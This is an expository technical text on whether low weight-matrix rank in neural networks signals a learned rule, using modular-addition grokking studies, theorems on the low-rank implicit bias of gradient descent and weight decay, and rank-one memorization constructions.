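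Cross-entropy does not always lead to few frequencies, even though it sets no fixed target for each score. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied one-hidden-layer networks with squared activations, trained with cross-entropy and a very small penalty on the weights. This training favours the network with the largest margin for a given size of weights, where the margin is the smallest gap over all the sums. They proved that, with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, every network with the largest possible margin uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, with just one per hidden unit.

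The modulus-5 table shows why. If the cosines have a fixed total size, the correct output and the average of the wrong outputs are also fixed. The largest wrong output is therefore lowest when all the wrong outputs are equal, which requires every frequency. Spreading the total over more units does not increase the penalty used in the proof. That penalty is the sum of the cubes of the units' sizes, so doubling a unit's weights multiplies both its contribution to the outputs and its share of the penalty by eight.

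The proof does not strictly cover Mehendale and Chopra's network, which has 128 hidden units, while the theorem requires 384. Their experiments suggest that the loss explains only part of the difference. When they trained the one-hidden-layer network with cross-entropy at a higher learning rate, the first matrix ended with an effective rank of about 71, lower than the 104 reached with squared error but still far more than the transformer needs. They attribute the remaining gap to architecture. The transformer passes both numbers through one shared embedding, so its later layers receive an input that already lies in a few directions.

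McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tested the effect of architecture more directly. A network with one hidden layer and no embedding used all the frequencies. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced this to a handful. The researchers don't know why, but weight decay may contribute, because the more matrices are multiplied together, the more it tends to favour a few strong frequencies over many weak ones.

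Networks with embeddings still differ by architecture. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares such networks on addition mod 97, with one run of each. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's energy in a transformer but only about 75% in two networks without attention. The training method also matters. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), changing the learning rule made networks trained on addition mod 31 depend on more frequencies.

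### Larger moduli

If a network uses a few frequencies, how many does it need as the modulus grows? McCracken and colleagues proved a bound for m randomly chosen frequencies of equal strength. For modulus n, the correct output beats every other by more than m/10, with a probability of at least one half, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n}{\ln(10\pi) - 1} \approx 0.82 \ln n.$$

This is one setting of their general formula, which allows other margins and probabilities. It gives the following numbers:

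| Modulus | Frequencies that suffice | Directions at two each | Share of the modulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 4 | 8 | 7% |
| 1,009 | 6 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 10,007 | 8 | 16 | 0.16% |

The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, both in transformers and in networks without attention. In these architectures, the embedding of a structured solution should therefore use a smaller share of the available directions as the modulus grows, whereas in a network like Gromov's the share stays close to 100% at every size.

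Fewer frequencies can also work, though the margin is smaller. A single frequency gives the right answer for any prime modulus, but McCracken and colleagues found such networks only at the edge of the range of training settings they searched. Trained networks often have more frequencies than they need. Rangamani deleted two of the six frequencies from the recurrent network's readout without losing accuracy, but deleting a third lowered it to 87%. A trained network's rank is therefore often above the minimum for the task, and predictions of it should allow for redundancy.

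### Other groups

Modular addition is a special case of combining two elements of a *group*, a set of operations that one can chain together and undo. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such tasks in the same general way, using representations. A representation assigns each element a d-by-d matrix so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The network looks up the matrices for the inputs a and b, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer.

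A d-by-d matrix has d² entries, so each representation needs up to d² directions in the embedding. For modular addition, the matrices are 2-by-2 rotations, whose four entries are the same cosine twice and the same sine with opposite signs, so each frequency needs only two directions.

Chughtai and colleagues looked most closely at a network trained on the reorderings of five objects. Two representations, one of dimension 4 and one of dimension 1, explained nearly all of its embedding, so the predicted rank is 4² + 1² = 17. The measured rank was also 17, out of a possible 120.

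But the rank depends on which representations a network learns. Apart from the trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything, this group has representations of dimension 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A network that used the one-dimensional representation and one of dimension 5 would have rank 26. Over 50 runs, the networks most often learned two representations, but some learned more, and the learned representations were not always those with the lowest dimension. Networks without attention consistently learned more representations than transformers. Morwani and colleagues proved that the largest-margin solution for a wide enough one-hidden-layer network uses every representation except the trivial one, which gives a rank of 119.

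A correct prediction doesn't prove that the proposed algorithm is right. As McCracken and colleagues recount, Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions. They concluded that the networks sort the elements into subsets, called cosets, rather than multiplying representation matrices. The rank is 17 whichever account is correct.

Rank has an advantage over Fourier frequencies because it doesn't depend on how the inputs are ordered. Every non-zero number mod 97 is a power of 5, so multiplying two of them is the same as adding their exponents mod 96. A network could solve multiplication with a few waves in the exponents, and those waves would look irregular when plotted against the numbers. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a few dominant frequencies are common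 after training on addition, but that multiplication requires a different Fourier measure. Reordering the rows of an embedding doesn't change its singular values, so an embedding built from a few waves would have low rank in either order.

### Different steps with the same rank

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that transformers can add on a circle in at least two ways. The "clock" is the algorithm described above, which multiplies coordinates to add the angles. The "pizza" starts from the same circles but takes the midpoint between the points for a and b:

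$$\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cdot\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The midpoint's direction depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. With modulus 5, the pairs (1, 1), (0, 2) and (3, 4) all sum to 2, and their midpoints are (0.31, 0.95), (0.10, 0.29) and (−0.25, −0.77). These lie on one line through the centre, with the third on the opposite side from the other two. By using absolute values, the network can treat the two sides alike and identify the line. The method works poorly when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre. Another frequency can handle those pairs.

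Which algorithm appears depends on the network's width and on how strongly its attention varies with the input. Some networks run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel. Rank would not distinguish the two algorithms, because both need two embedding directions per frequency and pass on two numbers per frequency after attention.

Researchers disagree about how different the two methods are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesizes that both compute the same map from pairs of points on a circle to a single point, through different intermediate steps. McCracken and colleagues likewise place them under one abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the possible answers and the network combines this information. On either view, the rank indicates how many circles the network uses but not how it performs addition on them.

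### When the algorithm is unknown

To interpret a measured rank, we need a predicted rank to compare it with. But for most tasks nobody has worked out the algorithm, so we have no prediction, and Yunis recommends measuring rank in those cases.

If the algorithm's rank is unknown, one option is to predict how it should change. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the complexity of memorizing grows with the training set while that of a general rule stays constant. If so, training on more examples of the same task should raise the rank of memorizing networks and leave the rank of structured solutions roughly unchanged. This works only if the matrix's rank can still increase, and in a network like Gromov's the matrix has full rank from the start.

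The strong singular directions can also suggest what the algorithm is. In the recurrent network's readout, Rangamani found that the 12 strongest directions came in six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. Someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have plotted those directions against the possible answers, seen waves, and guessed that each frequency takes two directions. They could then use that guess to predict the rank of the embedding and of networks trained from other starting weights, and check those predictions.

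If the directions show no recognizable pattern, the rank can still be compared with that of untrained and memorizing networks of the same design. A rank far below both would be some evidence of a structured solution, but a rank close to theirs would be inconclusive, because a compact rule can also produce a full-rank matrix.

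## How training lowers rank whatever is learned

Gradient training tends to favour low-rank solutions among those that fit the data, and weight decay often lowers the rank further. Part of a fall in rank may therefore be unrelated to the rule a network learns. One has to estimate how far the rank would have fallen regardless of the rule before treating the fall as a sign of structure.

The tendency of gradient training toward low-rank solutions is called the *low-rank simplicity bias*, after the title of a paper by Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021). The clearest proofs cover networks without nonlinear steps, where the whole network is a product of matrices.

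### Filling in the gaps of a matrix

Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. The known entries are the training examples, and the missing ones are the test. Infinitely many matrices fit the known entries, so the result depends on which of them the method finds. One method writes the matrix as a product of two square matrices, starts both near zero and adjusts them by gradient descent until the product matches the known entries. The product can have any rank, but its rank tends to be low.

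In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured that gradient descent on a factorized matrix finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm if its steps are small enough and it starts close enough to zero. They proved this in a special case. In their experiments, gradient descent tended to find solutions with a low nuclear norm even with far too few measurements to recover the matrix, although it did not always reach the exact minimum. The conjecture was attractive because minimizing the nuclear norm is a standard way to recover low-rank matrices, and mathematicians already knew a good deal about when it works.

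*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested the conjecture on random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With many known entries, gradient descent and nuclear-norm minimization gave the same answer. With fewer, gradient descent reached a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm. This effect was stronger with a product of three matrices than with a product of two, and the three-matrix product also recovered the hidden entries more accurately.

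*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample to the claim that gradient descent finds the matrix completion with the smallest nuclear norm. The example is a 4-by-4 matrix with six known entries, four equal to 100 and two equal to 1. The completion with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400. Another completion has rank 1, and its entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th numbers in the list (1, 100, 1, 100). Its nuclear norm is 20,002, about fifty times as large, yet gradient descent from a vanishingly small start converges to it.

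### Why large singular values grow faster

The preference for low rank comes from the way gradients pass through a product. Take N factors that are single numbers, all equal, with product σ, so that each factor is σ^(1/N). Suppose the loss pulls σ upwards with strength g. The pull on one factor is g times the product of the other N − 1 factors, which is g σ^((N−1)/N). A small change in that factor then changes σ by the change times σ^((N−1)/N) again. Adding up the effects of all N factors gives

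$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = N\, g\, \sigma^{\,2-2/N}.$$

Arora and colleagues proved that each singular value of a product of N matrices follows this equation, where g is the pull of the loss along that singular value's direction. For a single matrix, the exponent is 0, so the speed at which a singular value grows doesn't depend on its size. With two matrices, a singular value ten times larger grows ten times as fast under the same pull, and with three it grows about 22 times as fast.

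Small differences in pull therefore become large differences in size. Suppose two directions start at size 0.001 and the loss always pulls half as hard on the second as on the first. The table shows the state of the second when the first reaches 1.

| Matrices in the product | Second singular value | Effective rank of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 1.04 |

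If the first direction is by then enough to fit the data, the pull disappears and the second direction stays small.

The theorem assumes infinitesimally small steps and *balanced* factors, meaning that the strong output directions of each matrix match the strong input directions of the next in both orientation and size. Weights that start near zero are approximately balanced, but ordinary networks don't start that way. In networks for images, speech and language, Yunis and colleagues found no such alignment at the start of training and only a weak, passing alignment among the strongest directions later. Effective rank still fell in nearly all the weight matrices, so the mechanism in those networks probably differs from the one in the theorem.

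### Low rank at any cost

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found an example in which low rank and small size conflict completely. Three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are known and x is hidden:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is −1 for every x, so the two singular values multiply to 1. As x grows, one grows and the other shrinks.

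| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Minimizing the nuclear norm would give x = 0, while minimizing effective rank would increase x forever without reaching a minimum, because the exact rank is 2 for every x.

Gradient descent on a product of two or more matrices makes x diverge about half the time. Under the assumptions of Arora and colleagues' theorem, the singular values of the product never cross zero, so its determinant keeps its initial sign. For common random starts, that sign is positive with probability one half. When it is positive, x times the bottom-right entry must stay larger than the product of the other two entries. Training drives those two towards 1 and the bottom-right entry towards 0, so x has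 to diverge. Razin and Cohen proved that every norm then grows at least in proportion to one over the square root of the loss, while the effective rank approaches 1. With ordinary small steps, they saw x grow as the loss fell, most clearly in products of three or more matrices.

The result is sensitive to the known entries. If the bottom-right entry is 0.1 instead of 0, x = 10 gives a matrix of exact rank 1, so x does not need to diverge.

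This example is a reason for caution in treating low effective rank as a marker of structure, because training lowers the rank without any evidence about the hidden entry. If the true value of x were 0, the low-rank answer's error would be unbounded. A preference for low rank helped produce correct answers for Arora and colleagues because the matrices they completed had low rank to begin with.

### Depth and nonlinear steps

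Huh and colleagues extended the idea to the features of ordinary deep networks. They argued that more layers make features of low effective rank more common, even among networks with random weights, and that such solutions often generalize well on natural data. To test the benefit, they replaced single matrices in image classifiers with products of several matrices. The products can't represent anything a single matrix can't, but accuracy on unseen images improved. Mehendale and Chopra point out that this replacement also changes the speed and path of training, so the improvement may not be due to rank alone. Because depth itself favors low effective rank, the same effective rank is weaker evidence of structure in a ten-layer network than in a two-layer one.

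ReLUs, which set negative numbers to zero, complicate the theory. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) proved that gradient training of ReLU networks may fail to minimize rank even approximately, even for most datasets of two examples. They also proved positive results for deep networks with small weights. According to Galanti and colleagues' summary of one of these results, if a network of some depth L′ can separate the data into its classes, then in a deeper network that fits the same data with the smallest possible weights, every layer after the first L′ has a rank of at most about 2.

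A rough explanation is that once the early layers have computed the answer, the later ones only have to pass it on. If all the singular values of those layers were below one, the signal would shrink at every layer and eventually vanish. Keeping a few directions strong and the rest near zero preserves the signal with the smallest weight norm. A ReLU blocks negative numbers, so passing on a number that can have either sign takes two channels.

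That theorem describes the best possible solution but does not show that training reaches it. It also implies that the last layers of a very deep classifier could have low rank because almost no computation is left for them, so their rank would reveal little about how the earlier layers computed the answer.

### How weight decay erases old weights

Galanti and colleagues gave an argument that covers nonlinear networks and requires no assumption about the data. It applies to training that combines weight decay with *stochastic gradient descent*, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

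A fully connected layer multiplies its input vector u by a weight matrix W. For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \delta\, u^\top,$$

where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of u, so its rank is at most 1. A batch of B examples gives an average of B such matrices, with a rank of at most B.

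With learning rate μ and weight decay λ, each step first shrinks W by the factor 1 − 2μλ and then subtracts μ times the batch gradient G. After n steps,

$$W_T = (1-2\mu\lambda)^n\, W_{T-n} \;-\; \mu\sum_{j=1}^{n} (1-2\mu\lambda)^{j-1}\, G_{T-j}.$$

The sum contains n gradients of rank at most B, so its rank is at most Bn. The other term holds everything from before the last n steps, and it shrinks exponentially as n grows. One can therefore choose n just large enough to make the old weights negligible. If the size of W has settled down, W divided by its norm is eventually within a distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

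$$\frac{B \ln(2/\epsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}.$$

The formula does not include width or depth. In one run, Galanti and colleagues trained a network 10,000 units wide on images with B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. With ε = 0.5, the old weights are negligible after about 866 steps, and six gradients per step give a bound of about 5,200. This is roughly half the width, so the bound does rule out higher ranks. But ε = 0.5 allows an error half as large as the matrix, and for ε = 0.1 the bound is about 11,200, which is more than the matrix's maximum possible rank. The bound is looser for convolutional layers because they apply the same weights at many positions in an image, and each position can add another direction to the gradient.

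The derivation requires only a differentiable loss and does not depend on the labels, so the bound is the same for a network that learns a rule and one that memorizes random labels with the same settings. When the bound is tight enough to force a low rank, the low rank is not evidence that the network has learned a structured solution.

In the grokking experiments, however, the bound is far too loose to guarantee low rank. Mehendale and Chopra's transformer trains on all 2,822 training pairs at every step, and each step multiplies its weights by 0.999. The same calculation with ε = 0.5 gives a bound of 3.9 million for matrices whose rank cannot exceed 128. With one pair per step, the bound would still be about 1,400. The proof also doesn't cover AdamW, the optimizer used there, which rescales each weight's gradient separately and can turn a rank-1 gradient into a higher-rank update.

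The argument correctly predicts whether changing a training setting raises or lowers the rank. Galanti and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier and found that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average rank. Without weight decay, batch size made little difference. They measured rank by counting the singular values above a small cutoff, but the singular values themselves suggest a milder change. In most layers, the number of large singular values was about the same for every batch size. Smaller batches made the large ones larger and the small ones smaller, which pushed more of the small ones below the cutoff.

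They also compared networks that all fitted their training data and differed only in batch size. Those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and better accuracy on new images. They call the effect of the bias on generalization marginal in the abstract, but suggest in the conclusion that the bias contributes. The more cautious reading seems right, because earlier studies had found that small batches improve generalization, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of rank.

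### Weight decay on a product

When two matrices A and B act in sequence with nothing between them, weight decay lowers the rank of their product more directly. As with query and key matrices, the cheapest way to get a singular value s is √s in each factor, at a cost of 2s. Summing over all directions gives

$$\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 \;\ge\; 2\,\|AB\|_*,$$

with the sum of squared weights on the left and twice the nuclear norm of the product on the right. The two sides are equal when the factors are balanced. A penalty on the squared weights of the factors therefore acts as a penalty on the nuclear norm of the product, the same quantity that Gunasekar and colleagues had expected gradient descent to minimize without any penalty.

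Such a penalty can remove directions entirely, unlike a penalty on the squared entries of a single matrix. Suppose the singular values that best fit the data are 1 and 0.1, the error is half the squared distance from those values, and the decay coefficient is 0.05. Weight decay on a single matrix divides both values by 1.1, giving 0.91 and 0.091, so the effective rank stays at 1.36. Weight decay on the factors of a product subtracts 0.1 from both, giving 0.9 and 0, and the effective rank drops to 1.

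Attention layers contain a second such product, of the value matrix and the output projection matrix. In *Weight Decay Induces Low-Rank Attention Layers* (2024), Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald found that ordinary weight decay substantially lowers the rank of both products, and that this can make language models worse. A low-rank attention product may therefore be due more to weight decay than to the task.

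The strength of the effect depends on the setting. Mehendale and Chopra consider the nuclear-norm penalty strong in their transformer, which uses a weight decay of 1.0, and negligible in their one-hidden-layer network, which uses 0.01. The inequality applies only loosely to AdamW, because AdamW rescales the gradients of the loss but not the decay.

### Changing the weight decay

Yunis and colleagues trained an image classifier with weight decay of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and an image generator, a speech recognizer and a language model with 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. Stronger decay lowered the effective rank of the weights in all four networks, until the weights collapsed towards zero. Yunis adds in a later thesis that moderate decay sometimes improved performance on new data. Models with very strong decay had a much lower rank but still generalized, until the weights collapsed. Networks that generalize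 can therefore have quite different ranks depending on the weight decay used in training.

But weight decay isn't the only cause of low rank. Yunis and colleagues also trained networks on modular addition without weight decay. With 30% of the addition table as training data, the network neither generalized nor found a low-rank solution. With 90%, it generalized, and its weights had low rank from early in training. Many of its singular values were above 1, and its weights were larger overall than those of the network that grokked with weight decay. Low rank accompanied generalization without any penalty to produce it, which is good evidence that low rank is a marker of structured solutions.

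In a transformer with strong weight decay, much of the fall in rank comes from the loss of the random starting weights. Mehendale and Chopra calculate that only 2% of those weights remain by step 4,000. By then, the effective rank of the matrix leading into the 512-number stage had fallen to about 60% of its initial value and levelled off, whether or not the network was about to grok. Someone who compared the trained matrix with its random start would count this whole fall as a sign of the algorithm.

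Weight decay alone doesn't explain the early fall, because shrinking every singular value by the same factor doesn't change the effective rank. The rank falls only if gradients keep some directions large while the rest fade. Suppose 10 of 128 singular values stay at 1 and weight decay shrinks the other 118 from 0.5 to 0.02. The effective rank falls from about 125 to 26, even though the ten largest values haven't changed.

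Low rank could still be a marker of structured solutions even if weight decay lowers rank whatever is learned. Weight decay shrinks the weights in every direction, and the directions that survive are those the training loss maintains. If memorizing requires more of these directions than a rule does, removing the rest makes the difference visible in the rank. Yunis similarly suggests that in grokking, the network first memorizes, and weight decay then pushes it to generalize by favoring low rank. On this view, a network's rank should be compared with the rank that the same decay would leave in a network that had learned no rule.

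### Weight decay can also keep rank high

In the one-hidden-layer network, stronger weight decay had the opposite effect over most of the range. Mehendale and Chopra trained it with squared error and raised the decay from 0 to 0.1. Grokking began only slightly later, at step 13,400 instead of 12,700, but the effective rank then fell by 0.5% instead of 14.9%. The rank of this matrix falls because its strongest directions grow late in training, and decay holds back that growth.

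A version trained with cross-entropy shows both effects. The table gives averages over five runs at each setting.

| Weight decay | Grokking onset | Final effective rank of the first matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | step 10,100 | 71 |
| 0.03 | step 4,500 | 99 |
| 0.1 | step 2,300 | 116 |
| 0.3 | never | 1.0 |

Over the first three rows, stronger decay brings earlier generalization and a higher final rank. The last row shows the collapse under excessive decay already mentioned. Using low rank as the marker would put the four settings in exactly the wrong order, with the network that learned nothing first.

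A constant inside the optimizer can also change the effective rank. AdamW divides the running average of each weight's gradient by a measure of its recent size plus a tiny constant, ε, that prevents division by zero. Late in the squared-error network's training, the gradients were so small that ε made up most of the divisor and determined the size of the steps. Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 to step 100,000 with different values of ε. The effective rank began at 115.1 and ended at 117.8 with ε = 10⁻⁶, at 104.8 with the usual 10⁻⁸ and at 94.7 with 10⁻⁹. All three networks got every unseen sum right throughout, so the differences in rank did not reflect whether a network had found the rule.

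### Rank that rises during learning

The growth equation for products of matrices also predicts that rank rises as the network learns more of the task, with strong directions added one at a time. If all the weights start close to zero, the direction with the strongest gradient grows first while the others stay small. Once its growth has lowered the loss, the next direction grows, and so on.

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) reported this pattern for transformers in *Transformers Learn Through Gradual Rank Increase*. They found that the rank of the difference between the current and initial weights increased progressively during training. Their proof assumes small initial weights and diagonal weight matrices, which are zero everywhere off the diagonal, but their experiments showed that the pattern can also occur without these assumptions.

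The rank of the full weight matrix can fall during training even while the rank of the learned change rises. The random starting weights have a high rank, and the learned change starts with a low rank that grows. As the learned change comes to outweigh the starting weights, the rank of their sum can fall. Whether the measured rank rises or falls depends on whether one subtracts the starting weights and on how large they were.

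Rank therefore need not fall as a network learns a rule. A network that starts with tiny weights could first drop to an effective rank near 1, when a single direction dominates, and then climb to the number of directions its algorithm needs. In that case, the rank at which it settled would be informative, and the climb would show that the network was adding structure.

### Estimating the baseline for a particular run

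No formula gives the baseline, but the influence of the starting weights can be estimated. With AdamW, the fraction of them left after t steps is (1 − μλ)^t, where μ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. In the transformer μλ is 0.001, so the starting weights are almost gone after a few thousand steps. In the squared-error network μλ is 0.00001, and 37% of them remain after 100,000 steps. Leftover random weights could therefore partly explain a high final rank in the squared-error network, but not in the transformer.

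If the starting weights are on file, one can subtract what remains of them:

$$W_t - (1-\mu\lambda)^t\, W_0.$$

Subtracting the starting weights from the trained weights gives the accumulated effect of the optimizer's updates. Researchers can track the effective rank of this difference alongside that of the full matrix. If the full matrix falls in rank while the difference doesn't, the fall probably comes from fading random weights. However, training may actively cancel some of the starting weights. The difference then contains those weights with the opposite sign, which makes its rank too high.

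A more direct estimate comes from a control run with the same architecture, starting scale, optimizer, batch size, weight decay and number of steps, but with no rule to find, for instance because the labels are shuffled. The rank the matrix reaches in that run is an estimate of how fitting the examples under those settings affects rank. Weakening the weight decay to stop a network from generalizing is a poorer control, because it also changes the baseline. For example, at a decay of 0.1 instead of 1.0, the transformer's starting weights would only have shrunk to two thirds of their original size by step 4,000.

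It also helps to repeat the successful run with small changes to the learning rate, the weight decay and ε, keeping only the networks that still generalize. The spread of their final effective ranks indicates how much the rank depends on these settings. In the experiment with ε, the spread was about 23 directions out of 128, more than twice as much as the same matrix's effective rank fell during normal training.

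## Comparing with networks that memorize

Control runs are needed because memorizing networks don't always have high rank. A network can store any table of answers, even a random one, with weight matrices of rank one or two, and on some kinds of data gradient descent finds such solutions. On images and in modular addition, however, memorizing networks have usually had a higher rank than comparable networks that generalize. How strongly low rank indicates a structured solution therefore depends on the rank a memorizing network would have after the same training.

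### A lookup table of rank one

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit any labels on any n examples. For inputs of d numbers, the network needs only 2n + d parameters: d weights for a direction that all the hidden units share, n thresholds and n output weights. Each unit projects the input onto the shared direction, subtracts its own threshold and sets negative results to zero. Because the units share a direction, the rows of the first weight matrix are identical and the matrix has rank one.

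Suppose four examples have projections 1, 2, 3 and 4 and labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. Thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and output weights of 0, 1, −1 and −1 give the right answers:

| Projection | Activations of the four units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 |

Each example switches on one more unit than the example before it. That unit's output weight can correct the network's answer for the new example without changing its answers for the earlier ones, so the method works for any labels and any number of examples.

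The same construction works for modular arithmetic. With the 194-number input of the one-hidden-layer network, a shared direction can project the pair (a, b) onto a + 97b, which is different for every pair. The hidden layer can then output the stored answer y as a single number. To turn y into 97 scores, give each candidate c the score cy − c²/2, which is highest when c = y. The second matrix then also has rank one. This network can therefore memorize any table modulo 97 with two rank-one matrices. The first matrix of Gromov's handwritten rule for addition has a rank of at least 192, so judging by rank would misidentify the lookup table as the structured solution.

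The construction also needs one hidden unit per example, so storing the 3,293 training pairs would take 3,293 units, while the network in the experiments has 128. Zhang and colleagues can spread the units over k layers, with about n/k in each, but the total stays the same. The weights also have to be very precise. With thousands of examples, the activations run into the thousands and have to cancel almost exactly, so a small error in one weight can make many answers wrong.

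Measuring the effective rank of the features instead of the weights would not reliably reveal the table. The 4-by-4 block of activations above has an exact rank of 4 but an effective rank of only 2.0. For evenly spaced projections, the effective rank approaches about 3 as the table grows, because the units' activations rise and fall together.

### A readout of rank two

The scores cy − c²/2 require a bias, a constant added to each output, and Mehendale and Chopra's transformer has none. Without biases, two directions are enough. Place the 97 possible answers at equal distances around a circle, and let the earlier layers send every input to the point for its stored answer. If the stored answer is y, candidate c gets the score

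$$\cos\frac{2\pi(y-c)}{97}.$$

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer, so this readout works for a random table as well as for addition. The readout matrix has 97 rows of two numbers each, and its effective rank is exactly 2.

The margin is tiny, however, because the two neighbouring answers score cos(2π/97) = 0.9979, only about 0.002 below the right answer. To assign the right answer a probability of 99%, the network has to multiply all the scores by about 2,500. If every answer had its own perpendicular direction, the gap would be 1 and a factor of about 9 would be enough. When the factor is split evenly between the readout and the vectors it receives, the squared weights of the rank-2 readout are about 275 times as large as in the perpendicular case. Low rank is therefore possible for any table, but it requires either high precision or large weights.

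Using a few more circles removes most of this disadvantage. The lookup table can place each answer on four circles with different frequencies, just as the Fourier algorithm does. By McCracken and colleagues' bound, at least half of random choices of four frequencies then give a margin of more than a tenth of the correct score. The readout has rank 8 and could be identical to the readout of a network that adds. Only the earlier layers would differ, since one network computes the point for a + b and the other looks it up. The rank of the unembedding is therefore not enough to establish that a network has learned the rule, even when it matches the predicted rank.

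### Low-rank memorization found by training

Training does find such constructions on some data. In *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) studied networks with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor γ instead of setting them to zero. Some hidden units add to the output and the rest subtract from it, and training changes only the first layer's weight matrix.

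Their theorem requires the inputs to be nearly perpendicular to each other. For n inputs, with R the length of the longest divided by the length of the shortest, the condition is

$$\min_i \|x_i\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{3R^2 n}{\gamma^3}\,\max_{i\neq j} |x_i\cdot x_j|.$$

With infinitely small steps of gradient descent, the first weight matrix then approaches, up to its overall scale, a matrix of rank at most 2. This holds for any labels, including random ones.

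This happens because training builds each unit's weights as a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs hardly overlap, a unit's response to an example depends almost entirely on that example's own term in the sum. All the adding units end up responding positively to the +1 examples and negatively to the others, which gives them identical weights. The subtracting units likewise share one set of weights.

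Take three perpendicular inputs of length 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1, equal numbers of adding and subtracting units, and γ = 0.1. Up to a common factor, the two sets of weights are

$$v = (1,\,-0.1,\,1), \qquad u = (-0.1,\,1,\,-0.1).$$

For the first input, the adding units contribute 1 and the subtracting units contribute −(−0.01), for a total of 1.01. The second input gives −1.01 and the third 1.01. Changing the third label only swaps the last entries of v and u. The same construction would fit a thousand perpendicular inputs with random labels using only two directions.

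Rank can also fall very early in training. Frei and colleagues proved that, with a smoothed leaky ReLU and small enough random starting weights, a single step of gradient descent reduces the stable rank to at most a constant, whatever the size of the network, and that it remains below a constant for the rest of training.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) extends the analysis to ordinary gradient descent steps without the smoothing. The result again assumes nearly perpendicular inputs and small starting weights. With a leaky ReLU, the stable rank of the weights tends to 1, both for the units that add to the output and for those that subtract from it. The bound on the distance from 1 shrinks as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so it only halves between a thousand steps and a million.

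For a plain ReLU, the proof shows only that the stable rank stays below a constant. For exactly perpendicular inputs, it approaches about 2, which a rough calculation can explain. A ReLU unit learns only from examples that activate it, and random starting weights activate each unit on about half of them. After long training, the weights of the adding units therefore look like a table of zeros and ones, with one row per unit and one column per +1 example. For a random table with 100 rows and 100 columns, the sum of squared singular values is about 5,000 and the largest squared value is slightly more than 2,500, so the stable rank is about 2. The effective rank is about 70, because the other 99 singular values are small but add up to far more than the largest. Stable rank can therefore make a network look simple even when its effective rank is close to the 80 or so of a random matrix.

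These theorems don't apply to modular addition as the networks here receive it. Each pair (a, b) has a squared length of 2, and two pairs that share a number have an inner product of 1. With 3,293 training pairs, the right side of Frei and colleagues' condition is at least 9,879, about 5,000 times too large. A linear rule can typically fit random two-way labels on only about twice as many examples as it has weights. With 194 weights, that is about 388 examples, far fewer than the 3,293 training pairs. In the theorems, by contrast, a linear rule can fit every possible labelling, and the trained network's boundary between the classes is linear.

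The conditions are more realistic when inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution, Frei and colleagues need the number of dimensions to grow roughly as the square of the number of examples, so 100 examples would need roughly 10,000 dimensions. Modular addition would also meet the conditions if each pair had its own input symbol, since all the inputs would then be perpendicular. But no network could generalize from that encoding, because the inputs for 3 + 4 and 3 + 5 would no longer have the 3 in common.

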